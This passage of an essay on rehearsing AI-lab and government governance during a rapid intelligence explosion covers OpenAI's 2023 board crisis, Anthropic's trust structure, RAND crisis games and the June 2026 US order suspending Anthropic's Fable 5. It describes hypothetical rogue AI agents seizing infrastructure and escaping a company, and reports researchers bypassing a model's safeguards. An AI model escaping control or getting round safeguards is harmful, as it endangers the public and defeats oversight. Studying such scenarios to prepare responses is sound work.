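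- **Friday 17 November.** The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, and put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks about bringing Altman back failed, and the board appointed a different interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it would hire Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him.
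- **Late on Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, who held valuable shares in the company. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The board did well on notice and quorum, because it met and voted without Altman. Its decision right was also clear, and the dispute was never really about its authority to dismiss him. The board was weaker on information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

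Altman's removal failed because OpenAI's directors could not enforce it. They could not make anyone work for his successor, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ the whole staff. The directors also gave employees almost no evidence for the decision. Their financial independence did not help much, because the people who had to accept the decision stood to lose a great deal of money from it.

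Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that, in the same month, Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. An exercise could plausibly use a merger offer from a rival as an inject, since a real lab has had to answer one in the middle of a crisis.

This is a single case, in which the board dismissed a person rather than halting a training run. An order to pause would probably have met less resistance. But a chief executive might refuse it, and the board would then have to resort to dismissal again.

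Staff could also have less power in an intelligence explosion. They won in 2023 because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI systems do most of the research, a walkout does less damage, and the outcome depends more on who holds the passwords to the computing clusters. This would help the board only if that person were loyal to it. A control team can test this by having the chief executive ignore the board's vote and then asking the directors whom they would call.

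### What has changed at OpenAI

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks this matters less than the foundation's veto rights and its obligation to the attorneys general to focus on safety and security.

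That view is reasonable for ordinary product launches, but an intelligence explosion would happen largely before release. The committee's clearest power is over releases. It may not be able to stop internal research within days, and an exercise should ask the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it could.

The foundation's independence was also limited at the time of the restructuring. Every foundation director except Kolter was also a member of the company's board, so in overruling the company they would have been overruling a board they sat on. Kolter could attend that board's meetings as an observer. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, so a halt that lowered the company's value would reduce the money the foundation has for charity.

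### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Two bodies share control of Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, the trust had four of the seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

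Neither body runs the lab. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that gives the trust direct power to dismiss Amodei. If the trustees wanted a halt and the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them. Suppose the trustees need three days to agree, ten to find replacements and seven to brief them, and the new board needs three to meet and vote. Those 23 days would take up the whole fourth step. The trustees could save more than two weeks by keeping a list of people who know the subject and have already agreed to serve, and a drill could check that the list works.

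The trust's majority on the board has also been less secure than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the charter in force in early October. One of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since a resignation in May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director with no conflict of interest in the matter, so a three-to-three split over whether to overrule Amodei could have gone his way. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority. The listing came with a new charter, so an organiser would need to check the current rule on ties and who fills the fourth seat.

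The trust's other powers are unclear. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops found a weaker provision in the charter, which requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The difference matters in a crisis, and trustees who start an exercise without knowing whether they can block a transfer or only be told about it will first have to consult lawyers.

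The trustees get some of their information through the company. Anthropic expects the Anthropic Institute's work to become an important input to the trust. This gives the trustees a source other than the chief executive, but the institute's head, Jack Clark, is also an Anthropic co-founder. The trustees would have trouble checking technical claims on their own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with a fifth seat empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a group could make good decisions if it had its own technical adviser, and an exercise can show whether the trustees ask for one.

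The trust's members are only partly free of financial interest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a ban on holding shares cannot remove a trustee's interest in future employment at the company.

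The board includes two of the founders. Dario Amodei owns about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a 10% fall would cost him about $2 billion, though he has pledged to give most of his stake away and so would bear less of that loss himself. His sister Daniela Amodei is president of the company and chair of the board, so the person who would normally chair a meeting about overruling management is part of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a lead independent director and a safety and risk committee, which includes two of the directors elected by the trust. Evaluators should find out whether the lead independent director can call a meeting alone, and whether the committee can order a halt or only recommend one.

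The founders' 50.1% is not much use for making decisions within days. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three others. If they cannot form a majority, their shares are generally voted in proportion to the public shareholders' votes. Delaware also normally requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, though a charter can allow written consent instead. The votes are more useful as a threat. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's structure therefore gives them some of the influence that OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get in 2023.

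Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was asked whether it could and told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, "Yes, I think we could". Her answer seems closer to the truth. The trust makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it does not solve the enforcement problem that defeated OpenAI's directors.

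### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no outside board that could take part in an exercise. It belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud provider. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of its votes through special shares, and Brin works on AI at the company.

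Because the lab's safety framework leaves decisions to internal bodies, the most informative measurement may be how many days pass before an Alphabet director hears about an acceleration. Alphabet has the advantage that its other businesses earn enough to pay for a pause, and a halt would threaten a smaller share of its value than it would at a company that sells only AI.

### How other boards rehearse

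Boards in other industries mostly rehearse cyber attacks. In a typical session, an outside facilitator spends two or three hours taking directors through an attack that locks the company's files. The directors discuss whether to pay a ransom, which systems to shut down and when to tell the public. American listed companies have had to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Directors can usefully practise making that decision, because the four days start only once the company has made it. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier model also starts with a decision by the company.

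The evidence that tabletop exercises help boards is weak. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2022 found that breaches cost $2.66 million less on average at organisations that had a response team and tested their plan than at those that did neither. But organisations that test their plans probably have better security in other ways too, and the figure mostly reflects the work of technical teams, not directors.

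Banking offers a warning about relying on formal powers that nobody has tested. Regulators make large banks write plans for surviving a crisis or closing down safely, and European supervisors encourage banks to rehearse theirs. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and were due to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The bank could in principle have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its assets, but the Federal Reserve's review found that it had not tested its ability to do so in 2022 and did not have suitable arrangements in place. A test loan might not have saved the bank, but it would have exposed the problem while there was time to fix it. A lab's board could run an equivalent test by ordering a real halt to a small training run and checking whether the run stops.

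### A rival four weeks behind

Suppose a lab has a seven-member board. Two directors are executives, one represents an investor, and four are outsiders, two of whom own shares. On a Monday, the chief executive reports that research is running at eight times its old pace and that the closest rival is four weeks behind. Four weeks of research at this pace produce about as much progress as seven months did before. The executives want to start using the newest model for research on Thursday. The head of safety wants two weeks to check it first.

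Rough numbers help show what the directors disagree about. Suppose that using the model now carries a 6% risk of catastrophe and that two weeks of checks would cut this to 3%. Suppose also that the delay gives the rival a 25% chance of taking the lead, and that only the leading lab creates a serious risk. If r is the risk of catastrophe with the rival in the lead, the total risk with the delay is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × r.

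| Rival's risk if it leads | Total risk if the lab waits | Total risk if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.75% | 6% |
| 10% | 4.75% | 6% |
| 15% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 7.25% | 6% |

Waiting is better unless the rival is more than two and a half times as dangerous as the lab. If the checks would find nothing useful, waiting is better only when the rival is safer than the lab. These numbers are invented, but the directors should probably spend less time on how close the rival is and more on how careful it is and what the head of safety would do with the two weeks.

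Directors who own shares have a financial motive to believe that the rival is reckless and the checks are pointless, and they may believe it sincerely. Before the discussion, evaluators can ask every director to write down how reckless they think the rival is and how useful they think the checks are, then compare the shareholders' estimates with the rest. A gap among seven people would prove little, but it would give the board something specific to discuss in the debrief. The board could let everyone vote but require both directors without a financial interest to agree before the lab goes ahead. That would be better than excluding everyone with an interest, which would leave only two people to decide.

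On these numbers, a good board would choose the two-week delay unless it had real evidence that the rival was much more dangerous. It would list the checks, set the date of the next vote and offer the rival the same delay under an outside evaluator. Asking the executives to "proceed with caution" would be a bad decision, because it forbids nothing and gives the head of infrastructure no specific instructions.

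### Whether a board should defer

There is a serious case for letting the executives decide. They know the models and follow the evidence every day, while directors who meet a few times a year could easily stop the lab over a false alarm. OpenAI's directors tried to override their chief executive and lost their seats, which left the company with less independent oversight. Amodei also argues, in a reply that thezvi reproduces, that a company's good example changes the industry far more when the company is at the frontier. If he is right, a board that causes the lab to lose its lead could make everyone less safe.

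But the executives are also under the most pressure to continue, and they control most of what the board sees. In thezvi's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The argument about the frontier applies equally at every stage, so a board that accepts it once has no obvious point at which to reject it. The law does not force the directors to continue, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to weigh shareholders' money against its mission and the people its conduct affects. Even a board that rightly trusts the present executives will one day deal with others. As Fried says of governance in general, "You have to look beyond who are the people there now."

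The case for letting boards override executives is stronger, mainly because a board that always defers adds no protection when the executives are wrong. Directors could still leave research methods to the executives and keep the decision on whether to continue past a trigger agreed in advance.

The board can also set rules under which its own delays pause research. It could authorise AI-led research for 30 days at a time, and for shorter periods as the pace rises, so that a halt would not require a vote. If the directors fail to reach a quorum or cannot agree, the authorisation expires and the lab falls back on older models. This rule would sometimes stop good research needlessly, and a rival might benefit, but it would also give executives a strong incentive to answer the directors' questions and fill empty seats. An exercise can test the rule by making four directors unreachable on the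 day the authorisation expires and seeing whether anyone stops the research.

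## What governments would have to decide and how officials have played it

If a lab's executives want to carry on and its directors cannot stop them in time, a government may be the last body that can. Its officials would usually know less than the directors and hear about the problem later. They would face five decisions:

- Do they believe what the lab reports about its own research?
- Do they order a halt, offer support, or make support conditional on a slowdown?
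- Which department leads?
- What do they tell allies and rivals, and whom do they tell first?
- Which legal power lets them do any of this?

Officials can judge a lab's claim that its research has taken off partly by what the lab requests or offers. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true. A lab whose research had taken off would certainly ask for government support, but 30% of other labs would ask too, because support is always welcome. The request therefore raises the chance only to 27%. Suppose the lab instead offers to pause under inspection. If 20% of labs with a real take-off would make that offer, and only 2% of the others, the chance rises from 10% to 53%. These numbers are invented, but an offer to give something up should generally count for more than a request for money.

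### How a "Day After" exercise works

Much of the public evidence on how officials approach such decisions comes from RAND. By October 2025 it had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, which Girven puts at more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, set out the method, which takes two hours:

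1. RAND invites ten to sixteen people for their careers and knowledge. They do not have to prepare.
2. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They represent a department's interests but need not imitate its current head. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting.
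3. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the crisis, the world is much as it is today. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a response to the president.
4. The expert returns with an update, usually a bad one, and the players discuss what to do now.
5. The facilitator asks them to judge their first recommendations in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.
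6. Analysts go through the notes for the judgements on which the discussion turned, the capabilities players wanted and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that they lacked.

The format is easy to repeat and takes little of busy people's time. But with twelve players sharing two hours, each gets at most ten minutes to speak, and less once the briefings are subtracted, which is enough to state a position but probably not to change anyone's mind.

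### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the RAND game closest to an intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the game. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a performance threshold for AGI and asks for direct government support.

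The players had to decide how much to believe each claim. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These forms of help would arrive at very different speeds. In a fast scenario, new power stations would be finished long after the intelligence explosion was over, but officials could hand over a data set within weeks. A control team should make players say when their support would take effect and whether they would still want it then.

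Players disagreed mainly about what the United States would lose if China developed advanced AI first. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

Much of this depends on whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. A one-month lead could seem worth a serious risk of conflict if the advantage lasted for decades, but taking that risk would gain very little if rivals caught up within a year. Players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Without such an assessment, they relied on their own views of what AGI is, which also determined how much time they thought they had. Players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have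 required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

People with the same briefing recommended opposite policies because they disagreed about a technical question that nobody in the room could settle. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. A government could start on both before a crisis.

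The scenario may also have pushed players towards acceleration. They learned about the Chinese programme before the American breakthrough, and the company asked for help, so the natural question was how much help to give. None of the report's key takeaways mentions ordering the company to stop. An organiser could test this by giving half the groups the same breakthrough without the Chinese programme, or by having the company ask for an inspector instead of support. If the recommendations changed, that would show how much they depend on who presents the situation and in what order.

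A government can support a company without speeding up its AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites an earlier RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights. A good response to the company in Two Moonshots might be to offer that protection at once, on condition that the company lets government evaluators examine the model and does not use it for AI research until they have. Promising money and electricity in the first hour and leaving verification to a working group would be a bad response.

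### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency begins with an attack, whereas players in Two Moonshots decide how to respond to a claim. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents with unknown motives carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories.

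In every run, the preferred response depended on whom the players blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall further moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

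The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. Officials facing an ambiguous jump in research speed could make a similar list. Sending in an independent evaluator, tightening security around the weights and asking the board's safety committee to meet would all be useful even if the alarm were false.

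The players wanted to shut down specific vulnerable systems but did not know which ones to target or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. In the second turn, they considered ways to attack the AI agents, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any plan would rely on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

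These results are weaker evidence about officials than they seem. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had been principals, the most senior rank. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials and another almost entirely of analysts, but the report does not compare them. RAND also adjusted the scenario and the options between runs, which would make a comparison harder. All four groups raised the need to know who was responsible, so that result probably does not depend on who was playing.

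### The later games, and officials outside the United States

RAND has since published a synthesis of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of its five scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the other three are called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. It covers what players would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Another RAND synthesis covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios. The two syntheses cover overlapping periods, so both may include some of the same games.

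Combining the results of different games is a reasonable way to find capabilities that would help in many crises, but these syntheses record what players believed they would need. People in a two-hour crisis will nearly always ask for more information and a better plan, since they give up nothing by asking. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a biological scenario, also lists better monitoring, early warning and intelligence. It would be more convincing to give some groups the capability and see whether they decide any better. RAND has proposed something close to this for Robot Insurgency, where future players might be able to trace the attack quickly.

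European officials have played a version that is more relevant to labs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and with open weights, which anyone could download and run.

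The officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also depended on the developer's assessment of the risk, since they had no trustworthy way to check it. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Any government that invests heavily in a national AI champion would have the same problem in an intelligence explosion, and would be more reluctant to believe bad news the more it had invested.

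The European players did see that investment as useful, because public funding and government contracts could give officials leverage to demand more information. That leverage disappeared in the second turn, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason for an exercise about an intelligence explosion to include a turn in which someone steals or publishes the weights.

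Canada tried a longer format. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Participants came from government, universities and business, and worked partly in breakout groups. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the exercise. A full day gives people time to argue, and business participants can correct officials' mistaken ideas about companies.

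### What the games leave out

In Two Moonshots, the company appears only as a message from the control team. The players cannot find out whether its board disagrees with the chief executive, whether the head of safety thinks the claim is exaggerated, or whether the head of infrastructure would refuse an order to stop. An official who asks the company to pause gets whatever answer the organisers wrote. An exercise that tests all three groups needs people to play the lab's leadership and board who are free to refuse such requests.

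The games also have only two turns, and although the second changes the situation, events don't keep accelerating after it. Players in Two Moonshots never have to decide what to do when the company reports, three weeks later, that it has made as much progress again. An order that takes three months to carry out looks as good as one that takes a day, because the exercise ends before either takes effect. Organisers could keep most of RAND's method and add a third and fourth turn, each covering less time than the last, while the players' earlier orders are still being carried out.

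Finally, the players only advise the president. Nobody has to draft the order, find a law that supports it, or deal with the company's lawyers. This limits what the games can show about a government's actual ability to intervene, but it isn't a flaw, because RAND designed them to explore an uncertain problem.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made a real decision of this kind when it cut off access to two versions of an Anthropic model within days of their release. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events from sources on both sides. Anthropic gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and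 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| When (Eastern time) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Both sides |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies call that evening or the next morning | Axios' sources |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
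| Friday, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models and does not explain the threat | A source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | An order arrives barring all foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and access returns the next day | Anthropic |

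The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government's complaint was mostly about Anthropic's attitude. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" and claimed it had described its chief executive as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company's side also said that it never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details it could act on.

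On the technical question, Anthropic has the better case. It found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. But officials have published no evidence for their claim, made to Fox Business, that the bypass opened up the model's full hacking abilities.

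It is harder to say who behaved worse on the Friday, because the two sides disagree about what they said on the telephone. In an exercise, an observer on each end of the line would settle what was said. Organisers could reuse the episode almost unchanged by giving the government team an alarming report from a company with its own interests, and giving the lab team a 90-minute deadline and no explanation. The government team does well if it shows the lab the evidence, and the lab team if it offers a temporary restriction while it asks for that evidence.

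The two sides settled in 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often than before. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to proactively look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

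RAND's players kept asking for better technical verification before they committed themselves. In this episode, real officials acted within a day on a disputed report, although the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. One case cannot show how officials usually behave, but it suggests that calm players in a seminar room may wait longer than a real government would.

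### Legal powers and who uses them

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it has never used them so broadly.

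An export control is a poor way to stop an intelligence explosion. By Anthropic's account, the June order did not prevent its American staff from using the models, so they could have continued AI research without their foreign colleagues. The order would have slowed a lab with many foreign researchers, but only as a side effect. If players say they are "using export controls to halt the research", the control team should ask them exactly who has to stop doing what.

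The rest of the government's framework is voluntary. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed another order that expressly disclaims any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. It gives the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before other trusted partners receive it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

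The order has two gaps. First, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency decide which models the order covers by testing their hacking abilities. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. Second, the 30 days come before release, while most of an intelligence explosion would take place inside the lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that leading AI companies accepted the resulting framework in August, but that its details are hard to check because the government is keeping it private.

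Officials can also make informal requests of labs. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, other labs might well agree to a request to pause. Informal pressure therefore gives officials real power in the short term, but it depends on the lab fearing what would follow a refusal, and it gives neither side a rule for when the pause should end. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

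It is also unclear who would be in charge. In June, the White House pressed Anthropic by telephone, Commerce imposed the controls, and the Treasury became increasingly involved. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as chairman with three vice-chairs, and lists the vice-president and the defence secretary among the members. The force has 120 days to report on the risks. To test whether its creation has settled who is in charge, the people running an exercise can ask each official separately, before play begins, who would sign an order to stop a training run.

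### Reporting deadlines in a fast scenario

A government has to learn of an incident before it can decide how to respond. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. For the fast scenario described earlier, the table shows how much research a lab would complete during these and other delays, measured by how long that research would have taken at the old pace.

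| Delay | Starting on the first day | Starting at month 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 6 days of progress | 7 weeks |
| 15 days (California) | 1 month | 8 months |
| 18 days (length of the controls on Fable 5) | 5 weeks | 9 months |
| 30 days (government's early access) | 2 months | 20 months |

The 72-hour rule still works quite well late in the scenario, but under the 15-day rule, officials could receive an accurate report about a model the lab had nearly finished replacing.

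But the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Both laws mainly cover failures, and a sudden acceleration in research might not qualify if nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped control. The lab could then legally report nothing. The Super Intelligence Force's charter, as Hindustan Times describes it, has the same weakness, because it proposes considering whether labs should have to report only security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. A rule for an intelligence explosion would need a trigger based on speed, such as a duty to report within 72 hours once the lab estimates that its research pace has doubled.

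### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight the accord calls for: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that he also called the approach "self-policing".

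CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

The board committee could matter at Google, whose AI lab has no board of its own. If Google keeps its promise, officials would know which directors to call. The auditors could also give directors information that does not depend on the chief executive.

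The accord adds much less to the government's own power. It names hacking, biological and chemical risks, but sets no limit on the speed of AI research and no condition under which anyone must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Two labs could therefore pass very different audits. The auditors report to the companies' boards, so an official who wanted their findings would have to ask for them. An exercise should include someone playing the auditor, and evaluators should note whether the government team calls that person.

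### The case for a hotline

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted officials to have set up a back channel to China before the crisis. They reasoned that a rogue AI would threaten both countries, and that a government cannot build trust with a rival while deciding whether to treat it as the attacker. The European officials similarly found that diplomatic negotiations in general were too slow to start during the crisis.

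The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI hotline would serve a similar purpose if, for example, an American official needed to tell Beijing, "An AI agent has escaped from one of our companies. It is attacking your networks without our authority, and these are the addresses it is using." That message would be far more useful in the first hour than after China had begun to retaliate.

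An intelligence explosion without an attack is a harder case. Telling a rival that an American lab has doubled its speed might persuade the rival to accelerate or to steal the model. A government could also use the hotline to claim falsely that it had stopped its own labs. The players in Two Moonshots who feared falling behind would probably cite both risks as reasons to stay silent.

These arguments are good reasons for officials to be careful about what they say on the hotline, but they don't justify going without one. A hotline does not oblige anyone to reveal a lab's results, and officials need not rely on a promise to pause that they haven't verified. The two governments could agree in advance on a few kinds of message, such as a warning about an escaped agent, a request for help isolating a data centre, or notice that a sudden shutdown of computers is a safety measure and not preparation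 for war.

The line would also need someone at each end who understands the message and can reach the people with authority to act. Officials can practice this without a scenario by sending a technical question at an unannounced hour and timing the reply.

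## Games that put companies, states and AI systems in one scenario

A hotline helps only if each government believes what the other says on it, and an exercise for American officials alone cannot show whether Chinese officials would believe the Americans. RAND's "Day After" games have a similar gap, because the AI company appears only through a message from the control team. Several groups have built games in which players represent both governments and companies, and in some a player also represents the AI. These groups have run their games often enough to see patterns, although some result from the games' rules.

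### Why the sides need to play together

Suppose two equally advanced labs must each choose whether to pause or race before knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for one lab, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are illustrative and apply equally to the other lab.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 8 | 2 |
| Lab races | 7 | 4 |

If the lab thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 8q + 2(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q). Pausing is better only when q is above two-thirds. If each lab puts the other's chance of pausing at 60%, both will race and get 4, although they would each get 8 if both paused.

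Separate exercises cannot test whether two rival labs could come to trust each other, because the organisers of each exercise have to write the rival's move. Players will sensibly pause if they are told that the rival has paused, and race if they are told that it has not. In a joint game, evaluators can privately ask each team, before it commits to a decision, how likely the other is to pause. If both teams say 60%, the debrief can explore what would have raised their estimates to 70%, such as an inspector both accept.

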